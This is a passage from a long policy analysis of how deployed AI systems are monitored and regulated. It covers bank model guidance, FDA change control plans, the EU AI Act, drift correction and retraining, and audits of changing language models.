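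Patients' results could be a better signal than the monthly sample. Nolla's patients have weekly check-ins, and those who don't improve move to a clinician, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. A monitor could track the share who move across all patients, instead of relying on a tenth of the prescriptions. The company already sends the state monthly reports with patient numbers and observed outcomes. KSL also quotes Nolla's chief medical adviser as saying the company tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. Those tests could provide much stronger evidence about ordinary errors than the first 100 patients can, but only if the cases resemble the app's current users and the photographs they take.

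### Bank models from 2011 to 2026

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk that covers comparing a model's forecasts with what happened. It is usually known by the Federal Reserve's number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, adopted it in 2017.

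SR 11-7 divided validation into a review of the model's design, ongoing monitoring, and outcomes analysis. In ongoing monitoring, banks were to check whether changes in their products, customers or markets meant that they should adjust or replace the model, and to look at how often staff overrode its results. Outcomes analysis included back-testing, which compares forecasts with actual results from a period that the developers hadn't used. Because some forecasts take years to test, the agencies also recommended early-warning measures that start soon after a model goes into use. Banks were to review each model at least once a year.

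Suppose a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers, or 200 people, will default, and 260 do. Defaults aren't independent, because a recession affects many borrowers at once. If they were, chance would rarely move the total by more than about 27, and a miss of 60 would clearly show that the forecast was too low. Besides comparing totals, the bank therefore has to check whether the model still identified the riskier borrowers, as the monitor in *Which Loans, Not How Many* does. If it did, the bank may need only to recalibrate the predicted risks. Otherwise, it may need a new model.

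On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced this guidance. The Federal Reserve's version is SR 26-2, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) is the bulletin for national banks. The new guidance keeps the main ideas of validation, monitoring, outcomes analysis and testing during development, and also covers governance and models bought from vendors. The agencies now expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also matter for smaller banks with many complex models or unusual activities. They also withdrew several older documents, including a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

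The new guidance contains no enforceable standards, and the OCC adds that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The 2011 document was also guidance rather than law, but the new wording removes most of the pressure examiners could apply by citing the guidance. A bank that stopped comparing its forecasts with outcomes would still have to obey general banking and lending law, but examiners couldn't criticise it merely for departing from the guidance.

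This flexibility is defensible, because a community bank with one simple credit model doesn't need the same validation department as a national bank. The OCC had already clarified in 2025 that its guidance didn't require community banks to validate models every year. But the agencies could have scaled the requirements to a bank's size and still included a mandatory basic comparison of forecasts with outcomes.

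The guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks in several steps), because the agencies consider them new and fast-changing. A conventional machine-learning model for credit scoring still seems to fit the guidance's definition of a model, and so to be covered. Rapid change is a good reason not to prescribe detailed tests for banks' newest systems, but it doesn't justify leaving out monitoring, which is most useful when nobody can predict how a system will behave. In April the agencies said they planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

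### The two sectors compared

| | Medical devices | Bank models |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Results by patient group, site and equipment before release, then changes in inputs, users and performance | Soundness of the design, and forecasts against outcomes |
| Who measures it | The manufacturer, often with data from hospitals | The bank, including for models it buys |
| How often | No general interval for monitoring, but reports after deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions | At least yearly reviews under the 2011 guidance, now an approach tailored to the bank's risks |
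| Legal force | Incident reports and quality systems are binding, but monitoring plans usually aren't | The guidance isn't enforceable |

The FDA has stronger legal powers than the banking agencies, but the binding duties it imposes mostly apply after someone has noticed an event or defect. The banking agencies recommend comparing predictions with outcomes, which can detect a decline in performance that nobody has noticed, but they have given up the means to enforce this. A better rule for either sector would make the comparison a binding duty, at intervals that suit the risk.

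Banks also have more reason than device manufacturers to follow the advice voluntarily. A bank usually learns whether its borrowers repay, and it loses money if its model underestimates their risk. A device manufacturer may never learn patients' outcomes, and much of the harm from a missed diagnosis falls on the patient. Voluntary monitoring is therefore likely to work better in banking, except for mistaken rejections, because rejected applicants leave no repayment record.

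## What should follow an alarm: correction, retraining and renewed approval

Comparing predictions with outcomes protects people only if someone acts on the result. Most of the rules in Europe and the United States are about finding problems, and *AEGIS* notes that current frameworks have no systematic response when a medical algorithm's performance drifts.

### From a signal to a decision

After an alarm, someone has to confirm that the problem is real, find its cause, choose a response, test it, and tell users and, if necessary, the regulator. Confirmation comes first because the alarm may be due to a duplicated batch of records or a laboratory that changed its units. If the possible harm is serious, the hospital shouldn't wait for a full explanation before acting. It can require a second reader, stop using the system with one scanner, or switch the system off, as the University of Michigan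 did with its sepsis alerts in 2020.

The MHRA, the British medicines and devices regulator, gathered an expert group to work out how to respond to drift in medical AI. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) presents the group's consensus. The group included regulators, clinicians, data scientists, industry representatives and people who introduce AI into the health service. Patients had no part in the work, and six of the twelve authors list the regulator as an affiliation. The group reached its view in workshops, but the paper describes no vote or other formal method for settling disagreements. Its consensus is informed advice, but weaker evidence of wide agreement than a structured survey would be.

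The group recommends checking first whether performance has fallen, then whether the patients or measurements have changed, and finally whether people now label the outcome differently. This order is better than starting with the inputs, which can miss concept shift. The urgency of the response depends on the drift's speed, size, cause and likely harm. A sudden, large drift in a triage system may justify suspending it at once and notifying the authorities, while a slow, small drift in a screening tool may need only closer monitoring and a planned recalibration.

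Rotalinti and colleagues concede that when several causes act at once, working out how much each contributed to a decline in performance remains an open problem. A sepsis alert, for example, can simultaneously change patients' condition, the tests doctors order and how both relate to the diagnosis.

### Matching the response to the shift

| What has changed | Response that can repair it | What the response requires |
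|---|---|---|
| A data feed is faulty | Repair the feed and leave the model alone | A comparison of logged inputs with the original records |
| Covariate shift towards familiar cases | Often none, or a new decision threshold | Evidence that accuracy in each group has held |
| Covariate shift towards unfamiliar cases | Restrict use, then retrain | Correct answers for the new kinds of case |
| Label shift | Recalibrate the predicted risks | The new frequency of the outcome |
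| Concept shift | Retrain, or withdraw the system if that isn't possible | New correct answers |

A covariate shift can require a decision even when the model remains accurate. If a hospital admits sicker patients, the model may still predict each patient's risk correctly, but more patients will exceed the treatment threshold and staff may not have time to treat them all.

Sometimes a new decision threshold is enough. Rotalinti and colleagues describe a retrospective evaluation in which a software update to mammography equipment tripled the share of women whom an unchanged AI system recalled for further tests. The solution they describe is to recalibrate the threshold for the new version.

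Label shift has a simple correction. If the share of people who are ill changes from p to q, and ill and healthy people otherwise look the same to the model as before, then

new odds = old odds × [q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)].

The odds of illness are the probability of illness divided by the probability of no illness. In the earlier example of a diagnostic test, the share who were ill fell from 10% to 2%, so the multiplier is (0.02/0.98) / (0.10/0.90) ≈ 0.184. A positive result used to mean a 47% chance of illness, or odds of 0.89. Multiplying those odds by 0.184 gives new odds of 0.163, or a 14% chance, which matches the share calculated directly from the population.

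The same correction works for a model that gives a risk score. Suppose doctors order a biopsy when the risk is at least 20%. After the shift, a true risk of 20% corresponds to an uncorrected score of about 58%. The hospital can either correct the scores or raise the threshold to about 58%, and the same patients will get a biopsy. The ranking of patients doesn't change, so the model needs no retraining.

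However, this repair is dangerous if the illness is as common as before and the test's sensitivity has instead dropped to 24%, which would produce the same rate of positives. Doctors relying on the corrected figures would then believe that 0.45% of people with a negative result are ill, when the true share is 8.6%, or 19 times as high.

Staff can usually tell the two situations apart with a small follow-up study. Among 50 people who tested negative, they should find about four who are ill if sensitivity has fallen. If the illness has become rarer, there is an 80% chance that they will find none. Real shifts may fit neither description exactly, and *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis* reports that correcting a model locally with a single parameter was unreliable when the patient group changed.

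### How retraining can make matters worse

Retraining can work well, as it did when Feng and colleagues tested a model of nausea after surgery. But a model can also learn misleading patterns from new data, especially when its own advice has altered the outcomes.

Suppose a model correctly estimates that 1,000 patients each have a 40% risk of deteriorating without treatment. The model alerts staff to any risk above 20%, so they treat all 1,000. Treatment cuts the risk to 10%, and 100 patients deteriorate. If the provider retrains the model on these records without accounting for treatment, the model learns that such patients have a 10% risk and stops raising alerts. If staff then stop treating similar patients, 400 of the next 1,000 deteriorate.

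The retrained model would look perfectly calibrated on recent test data, because those data come from the period when staff treated everyone. The provider therefore has to record treatments and estimate what the risk would have been without them, which may require a control sample like those discussed for monitoring.

Retraining can also improve results for one group while worsening them for another. In the example system, accuracy is 95%, 88% and 60% in groups A, B and C, which now make up 60%, 15% and 25% of cases. If retraining raises accuracy in C to 80% but lowers it in B to 78%, average accuracy rises from 85.2% to 88.7%, and a provider that checked only the average would release the update. But group B, which previously met the guarantee's 80% floor, would now fall below it.

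The third danger is judging many updates on the same test data. Suppose a provider tries 20 updates, all with a true accuracy of 90%, on the same 1,000 cases. If their errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 91.8% on average, by chance. Real updates share many errors, so the overestimate is usually smaller, but it grows as developers learn which changes raise the score. A provider can avoid this overestimate by testing the chosen update once on fresh cases.

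Before release, the provider can also run the update silently beside the current version and compare their results in every group. It should keep the old version so that it can reverse a bad update. Rolling back does not fix the original drift, though, because the old version was already failing.

### When a repair needs approval

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and retraining may well do so. AI devices cleared in 2025 took a median of 142 days, according to the consultancy Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review*. If a system handles 1,000 patients a week and its accuracy has fallen by three percentage points, it will make about 600 additional errors over 142 days unless the hospital restricts its use.

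Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, argue that the cost and paperwork of reassessment often lead manufacturers in Europe to sell static models. They offer this as expert opinion without measuring it, and one of them works for the device maker Philips. Still, manufacturers have a clear incentive to leave a declining model alone, because repairing it would mean more paperwork.

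Removing the approval step altogether could let any of the three bad updates described above reach patients. A predetermined change control plan is a compromise in which the regulator reviews the repair method before anyone needs it.

### How the FDA's change control plans work

Congress gave predetermined change control plans a specific legal basis in December 2022. The FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. A manufacturer submits the plan, which has three parts, with its application for the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without another application, provided it follows the plan.

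The description of modifications lists a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It states whether each change will be made automatically or manually, how often, and whether all customers will get the same version. Suitable changes include retraining on new data, accepting images from another scanner model, and improving performance for a particular group of patients. All changes must stay within the device's intended use. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises one of the FDA's examples, in which the plan for a skin-lesion tool could add smartphones that meet a minimum camera specification, but not heat imaging or a version for patients to use.

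The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers four subjects:

- **Data:** where new cases come from, who decides the correct answers, and how the manufacturer keeps test data away from developers.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change and what triggers it, such as observed drift or a set amount of new data.
- **Performance:** the metrics, statistical tests and pass marks, all fixed in advance.
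- **Release:** how the update reaches users, what they learn about it, and how the manufacturer monitors it.

FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest version. The comparison with the original is essential. If each update only had to come within one percentage point of the previous version, ten updates could lower accuracy from 90% to 80% without any failing. FDA also asks manufacturers that reuse test data how they will prevent their developers from learning too much about that data. If an update misses its pass mark because of a fault in the change itself, the manufacturer must record the failure and must not release the update.

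The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and how the protocol controls those risks. It also has to cover how the changes affect one another and what happens if the manufacturer makes them all.

An update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a form of lung scarring, is an example of this approach. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity on locked test data, with no patient in both the training and test sets. The protocol also required a check that performance had not dropped from the previous version by more than an accepted margin in any subgroup. These conditions directly address the second danger of retraining, and a locked test set reduces the third if the manufacturer doesn't keep reusing it.

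The guidance is only advice, but an authorised plan has legal force. A manufacturer that departs from the plan generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can seek to seize the product or stop its sale. However, the FDA does not count it as a departure if the manufacturer never makes a change that the plan permits. The manufacturer can therefore take no action when a drift trigger is met, unless the plan or another rule requires a response.

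### How many devices have a plan

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, found that 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had authorised plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that the public documents for 72% of the plans covered all four elements the researchers looked for: the changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how users would learn of updates.

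Use of predetermined change control plans appears to be growing. Innolitics counted plans for 10% of the AI devices cleared in 2025, and its *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) found references to them in 12 of 86 authorisations, or 14%. These counts are approximate. The FDA's database and its summaries conflicted for nine of the 34 radiology devices reviewed in *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, and the review had to resolve the differences.

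Most of the changes described in the radiology plans concerned retraining, compatibility with more equipment, and improvements to the algorithm. The public summaries gave no drift level at which the manufacturer would retrain. The confidential plans may contain one, but a hospital can't tell from the summary whether the manufacturer will act on an alarm.

The hospital may not notice an update either. Among devices with a plan for notifying users, 70% of the plans relied at least partly on changes to the label or instructions, while only 33% used the device's interface and 30% included writing to users directly. A doctor who has used a device for a year is unlikely to reread its instructions, so a change in what a score means should appear next to the score.

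### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". In Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, this means a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented are exempt.

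The exemption resembles an American plan but is much less detailed. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't say how precisely a provider must define future changes. A statement such as "We may retrain the model on new data" might be enough, or the provider might have to specify pass marks for every group. The Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification, which could settle the question.

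Unplanned retraining that restores a system's accuracy arguably "affects" compliance, although for the better. The definition is unclear about whether an improvement counts, so a cautious provider may delay a repair that its users need.

The two systems also differ in who reviews the plan. The FDA reviews every plan before it takes effect. Under the AI Act, a provider that assesses its own system, such as a hiring tool, can write its own exemption without outside approval. An outside body usually assesses medical devices, but the Act's concept of substantial modification has no direct equivalent in European device law, so a manufacturer may have to apply both sets of rules to one update.

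In December 2025 the Commission proposed adding change control plans to device law, and the legislation is still under negotiation. Freyer and colleagues welcome the idea but object that such plans cover only changes a manufacturer can anticipate. That limits their value after an unexpected event such as a pandemic, although a plan can still specify how to retrain on data whose content nobody could have predicted.

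### Fixed thresholds or case-by-case judgement

A regulator could let the provider decide how to respond to an alarm, or set a threshold at which the provider must act. Rotalinti and colleagues favour two thresholds fixed in advance, one for a warning and one for intervention. They give no numbers because the harm from errors depends on how the system is used. A few extra missed cases in emergency triage, for example, matter more than a few extra false alarms in screening.

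Judgement allows for such differences, but it also lets a provider with a commercial interest keep investigating while performance declines. A fixed threshold prevents this but can be triggered by chance variation. Suppose a rule suspends a system whenever its measured accuracy in a month falls below 85%, and the hospital labels 80 cases a month. A system with a steady true accuracy of 90% would have about a 5% chance of suspension each month and nearly a 50% chance over a year.

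A better rule would require the hospital to label another 250 recent cases after a month below 85%, and would restrict the system only if accuracy on those cases was also below 85%. The chance of wrongly restricting the stable system would fall to less than 1% a year. If true accuracy had dropped to 80%, the two steps together would still detect the drop about four times in five from the first month's data. The stable system would need the extra labelling about once every 18 months.

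How to restrict the system should remain a matter of judgement, because switching it off can also do harm if its replacement is worse. A hospital with no better alternative might keep a weakened model in use with extra checks. But the rule should set a deadline for deciding and require a written reason if the provider chooses to do nothing. *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology* recommends that monitoring plans name in advance the responsible staff and the possible actions, including recalibration, rollback and decommissioning.

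Rotalinti and colleagues also suggest that thresholds may need to change as the consequences of drift become clearer. That is reasonable, but a provider shouldn't be able to relax a threshold in response to an alarm. Any looser threshold should require the regulator's agreement and apply only to later data.

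## Language models and other general-purpose systems

A sepsis model does one job with one kind of input, while a language model generates text in reply to whatever a user types. Companies build many different products on the same language model. The term for such a model in European law is "general-purpose model", and the FDA uses "foundation model".

Nobody can list in advance all the requests a general-purpose model might receive, so there is no agreed distribution from which to draw a test set. The same model may summarise medical notes in one product and rank job applicants in another, and good results in one are weak evidence of good results in the other. The company that sells the product often doesn't control the model, because a separate provider runs it and can alter or replace it.

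The model can also answer the same request differently each time, because it chooses its words partly at random. Suppose two systems are each wrong 10% of the time. The first always fails on the same tenth of requests, and the second has a 10% chance of failing on any request. If an evaluator tries each request once, both score about 90%. If the evaluator tries each request 20 times, the first still fails on only a tenth of requests, but the second gives at least one wrong answer to about 88% of them. Evaluators still need varied requests, because asking 100 questions 50 times each produces 5,000 answers but covers only 100 questions.

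### Separating new requests from a new model

Distribution shift here means that users' requests change, for example because patients start asking a chatbot about a new drug. A change in the model is a separate problem, since it can change the answers to the same requests. A company can distinguish the two by logging requests and answers, then later running the old requests through the new model.

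| Model | Requests from | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old | January | 8% |
| New | January | 6% |
| New | June | 11% |

In this invented example, the error rate rose by three points between January and June because the requests became harder. The new model's error rate is two points lower than the old model's on January's requests, but it is five points higher on June's requests than on January's. A company that saw only the three-point rise might blame the new model and try to go back to the old one.

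This comparison needs the old model's logged answers but not the old model. It works well for single requests but poorly for conversations, because a user's second message depends on the first answer. To compare conversations, the company would have to simulate users or collect new conversations.

### When a benchmark average means little

Mukundan and colleagues argue that this dependence undermines the common practice of describing performance as an average. A developer can assign a probability to every possible request, but future users' requests may not follow those probabilities. What users type depends on their own choices, the model's earlier answers, the interface and the workflow around it, and developers can't tell from past conversations alone how these will combine. Any claim about average performance therefore rests on assumptions about how the test relates to future use. If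 nobody can justify those assumptions, the average is not a defensible guarantee.

An invented comparison of two medical chatbots shows how much depends on the mix of requests.

| Type of request | Unsafe answers, model A | Unsafe answers, model B |
|---|---|---|
| General information | 2% | 5% |
| Medicine doses | 10% | 5% |
| Emergencies | 30% | 20% |
| Average if each type is equally common | 14% | 10% |
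| Average if the shares are 90%, 8% and 2% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Model B is better on a benchmark with equal numbers of each type of question, but model A gives fewer unsafe answers if most users want general information. Before calling either average a guarantee, the provider would have to justify the share it assigns to each type and show that real questions of each type resemble the test questions.

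Published studies have the same limitation. Mukundan and colleagues cite one in which doctors judged four public chatbots' answers to 222 patients' questions and rated between 5% and 13% of them unsafe, depending on the chatbot. The study doesn't estimate how often chatbots give unsafe answers in ordinary use. In another study, 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. Those with a language model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those who used their usual resources, although the models did well when researchers tested them alone. Some users left out information or didn't follow good advice. Newer models may well do better, but a test without users would still miss this kind of failure.

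### Traffic samples, stated uses and stress tests

A provider could reply that it doesn't need to model the requests because it can sample them. Suppose it draws 400 of last month's conversations at random and reviewers find unsafe answers in 12. The estimated rate for the month is 3%, with a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points. The provider doesn't need a theory of why people made those requests, because it drew the sample at random from the month's traffic.

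I think a sample of real conversations can show how a model performed over the past month but not how it will perform over the next one. The provider has to assume that future conversations will be similar, which is least safe just after a change to the model or the interface. A sample also contains few rare requests. If 2% of conversations concern emergencies, a sample of 400 will include only about eight of them. And a new product has no traffic to sample. Its maker can first run it silently on real requests, but this won't show how users react to its answers, because they never see them.

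Another reply is to guarantee performance only for a stated use. Mukundan and colleagues themselves accept this, since a bounded workflow may have a defensible input distribution. They want regulators to require explicit limits on tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions, and evidence that the tests match those limits. For example, an evaluator can sample the inputs to a tool that summarises one hospital's emergency records.

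Even then, the provider has to define what counts as an error. In a study they cite of 100 emergency visits, 42% of GPT-4's summaries contained invented information and 47% left out something clinically relevant, yet the average potential harm was low. The provider should also test how often the summarising tool answers requests outside its limits, such as a doctor's question about a dose, because the guarantee doesn't cover that use.

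In a stress test, the evaluator writes difficult scenarios and reports which ones the system handled, without using probabilities. Mukundan and colleagues agree that this can support narrower claims. Suppose a chatbot sends patients to emergency care in all 300 scenarios that call for it. If the scenarios were a random sample of real emergencies, the evaluator could say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. But the evaluator wrote them, so the result doesn't support any estimate of the failure rate. A failed scenario is more informative, because it proves that the failure can happen.

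Benchmark averages don't guarantee how a language model will perform in use, but regulators can still measure a lot. They could require a stated use and stress tests before release, and regular random samples of real conversations afterward.

### A fairness audit repeated after a year

All of this evidence concerns a particular model, which its provider may change. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examines how long an audit remains accurate when the model can change. This matters in practice because New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools and accepts a result for up to a year.

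In the experiment, language models read a startup pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in university and in name, which signalled gender and origin. Each model judged all 216 combinations 25 times, making 5,400 decisions per pitch. The audit covered four models in September 2025 and six in September 2026, all with the same pitch. In October 2026 it covered six models with six pitches each, which brought the total to 248,400 decisions.

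By September 2026, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the name used in the original audit. Google and Mistral had retired their models, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek's from the service that the audit used.

The most consistent finding was a preference for founders from elite universities. Facchini measures this premium as the gap between the average amounts offered to the two kinds of founder, divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. He uses it only to see how long a measurement lasts, without assuming that the premium is unfair. The premium was positive in all 16 runs with the original pitch. Across the six pitches, it was clearly present in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch.

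For GPT-4.1, the premium fell from 0.47 to 0.37 in a year on identical prompts, and an advantage of 0.30 for French names over white American ones disappeared. A joint test of nine such effects showed a significant change (p = 0.005), but no single effect was significant once the analysis treated the 36 names, rather than the thousands of decisions, as the independent cases.

It is less certain whether the provider caused the change. The 2025 records don't show which model actually answered, and one repeat per model is too few to establish how much results normally vary. GPT-4.1's premium was stable over five weeks, at 0.37 and then 0.38, which supports the view that something changed during the year. But the premium of a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 0.34 to 0.17 over the same five weeks, and had moved from 0.27 to 0.42 within a single run.

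The successors of the four original models also favoured elite universities, but by different amounts.

| Provider | Premium, old model | Premium, successor | Gap in euros, old model | Gap in euros, successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.37 | 0.34 | 12,966 | 24,987 |
| Google | 0.42 | 0.41 | 32,141 | 21,051 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.77 | 31,421 | 75,055 |
| Mistral | 0.23 | 0.51 | 24,084 | 19,691 |

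The overall pattern of effects differed in every pair, although only DeepSeek's change in the premium remained statistically significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests. Only the OpenAI models were tested on the same day, so the other rows also include a year's gap between tests.

The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. Mistral's premium more than doubled even though its gap in euros shrank, because the successor model's offers varied much less. With DeepSeek's successor, the gap in the amounts funded founders received fell from €30,435 to €9,403, but the gap in the share of founders funded grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. Under a rule based only on the amounts funded founders received, this would count as a large improvement.

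Facchini treats an audit as expired once the named model's outputs no longer match its findings. A regulator also needs to know whether the model's pass or fail result would change. With a limit of 0.4 on the premium, GPT-4.1 would have failed in 2025 and passed in 2026. With a limit of 0.2, it would have failed both times, so the 2025 audit would still have led to the right decision.

### What providers promise about stability and notice

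Facchini also analysed 43 passages from the public documents and contracts of the five model providers and Together AI. None of the contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same or that the customer would get notice of a change to it. The notice periods appear in documentation that the companies can edit at any time.

| Company | Stated notice before withdrawing a generally available model | Notice for the model in the study |
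|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Model still available |
| Google | None stated | About 3.5 months |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Only a removal date found |

The study could compare stated and actual notice periods only for OpenAI and Mistral, and both companies gave half the notice they had stated. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. Two cases can't show how often this happens, and large customers may have negotiated better terms. One person classified the passages with help from a language model, so agreement between readers could not be checked.

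A fixed version name only partly protects against changes in a model's behaviour. Anthropic promises that its fixed versions won't change, but the promise doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. OpenAI acknowledges that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output. On 8 October 2026, Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced this in a changelog, but not in the model's responses.

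Facchini proposes that a model change should trigger a new audit and that every response should identify the version that produced it. Both ideas are sensible, but neither would detect an unannounced change to a safety filter, so customers should also rerun a fixed set of requests at regular intervals. Another proposal is to audit a provider's successive models as a class. That could show that a bias tends to persist, but the table of successors suggests that it couldn't show how large the bias will be in the next model. A company that runs a downloadable model on its own computers avoids unannounced changes, though its users' requests can still shift.

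### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

American bank guidance leaves out generative AI, but the FDA has begun to consider how to regulate it in medical devices. It published a discussion paper on 18 August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. According to the agency's page on the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. The paper also doesn't address whether the FDA has the legal powers needed to carry out the ideas it discusses.

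The paper assesses risk on two axes, the independence of the software and the harm that a wrong output could cause. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels of independence:

- information that doesn't direct the user to act
- information that directs an action
- action under a health professional's supervision
- fully autonomous action

Advice on treating poison ivy with hydrocortisone is low-risk, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care is high-risk, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make advice less directive. The FDA also recognises that a conversation can begin with general information and move towards instructions, so testing only the opening answer isn't enough.

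The FDA is considering a pre-release assessment of competencies, loosely based on how doctors qualify. The law firm WSGR describes three basic areas: safety (avoiding dangerous behaviour), clinical proficiency (doing the intended task) and generalizability (doing both across the conditions likely in practice). Systems that carry out tasks in several steps would face additional tests. The maker would have to test the finished product, because prompts, safety filters and the interface can change how the underlying model performs.

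The tests for generalizability include repeated runs, paraphrased questions, long conversations, and users with different dialects and levels of literacy. A second stage, clinical confirmation, could use past patient data, silent running, trained actors, clinicians' review of real cases, or a prospective study. The FDA also asks whether it should sometimes assess the clinician and the AI together, which would help detect communication failures that tests of the model alone miss.

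This approach suits open-ended systems better than a single accuracy figure does, but someone still has to decide what counts as a pass. Lenz points out that the paper doesn't explain how makers should set their acceptance criteria when outputs vary and the system may keep changing. This is a serious gap, because almost any system could pass an assessment of ten competencies if the pass marks were low enough.

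After release, the maker could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after changes to the underlying model. Independent clinicians could review samples of real conversations, and a monitor could look for drops in performance caused by new users, new data or new model components. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards.

Innolitics, a consultancy that sells regulatory services to device makers, supports this exchange because early studies are expensive and cover only one version of a product. Lenz observes that the FDA has offered similar exchanges before but has been reluctant to make them. The FDA's caution seems justified, because it generally can't require a monitoring plan for most AI devices. Devices could therefore reach patients with weaker evidence and no guarantee of monitoring after release. The exchange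 makes sense only if the monitoring is compulsory and the maker has shown that it can detect a harmful decline in time.

Generative AI-enabled medical devices are harder to regulate when an outside provider can change the underlying model. The FDA is considering controls for such changes, ranging from a record in the device maker's quality system to authorisation before the change takes effect, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A predetermined change control plan could cover some updates, but the maker may not know what the provider will change. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA also asks how contracts and technical controls could help makers detect updates.

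Innolitics suggests rerunning a performance test every night. This would limit how long an unannounced change goes unnoticed, but the maker would need one of the sequential methods described earlier to keep false alarms rare.

The FDA's other idea is a voluntary master file. A model developer would give the agency confidential information, which device makers could cite without seeing. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists possible contents, including the origin of the training data, known failures, results for subgroups and commitments about updates. Having a file wouldn't mean the FDA had approved the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its product is safe and effective.

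Master files could spare many device makers from each trying to obtain the same information. But the FDA acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose it, and unenforceable promises about updates are of little use. The two shortened notice periods that Facchini found are a reason to make such promises binding on any developer whose file supports a device application.

### European duties for general-purpose models

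The EU AI Act's separate rules for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation up to date and to give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. It doesn't require providers to announce changes to the model in advance.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and track and report serious incidents.

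The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, gives more detail on monitoring. It is voluntary, but providers that sign it can use it to show that they comply. For models with systemic risk, signatories commit to monitoring after release, for example through user feedback, incident reports and access for independent evaluators. They must update their risk report if its conclusions no longer hold, and generally at least every six months for their most capable models, with exceptions such as when the model hasn't changed.

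This monitoring mainly concerns very large harms, such as cyberattacks, loss of human control and help with biological weapons. It isn't designed to detect a three-point drop in a hiring tool's accuracy. The tool's provider must monitor for that under Article 72, once the high-risk rules start in December 2027. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a hiring tool can become its provider under Article 25 and take on the same duty.

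Facchini notes that the Act leaves the underlying model under its original provider's control and sets no notice period for changes. Article 25 does require the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. That agreement could include a notice period and a right to use the old version until the new one has passed its tests, though a small company may have little power to negotiate either.

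With longer notice, the company can detect smaller falls in accuracy. If the company labels 20 cases a week from a trial of the new model, it will have about 260 after three months. That gives it a good chance of detecting a five-point fall in accuracy, but not a three-point one.

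## Obstacles to binding requirements

Binding rules could protect hospitals and small companies that lack the bargaining power to negotiate for monitoring or notice of changes. But the rules would have to work where monitoring is technically difficult, expensive and commercially unattractive.

### What practitioners told NIST

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects practitioners' accounts of these difficulties. The report, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and numbered NIST AI 800-4, draws on three online workshops held in April and May 2025. One workshop had 33 federal officials, another had 26 outside experts, and the third had 157 members of a NIST consortium. In all, about 200 participants came from outside government. The team also reviewed 87 papers and grouped its findings by six kinds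 of monitoring.

| Kind of monitoring | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? |
| Operations | Does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure? |
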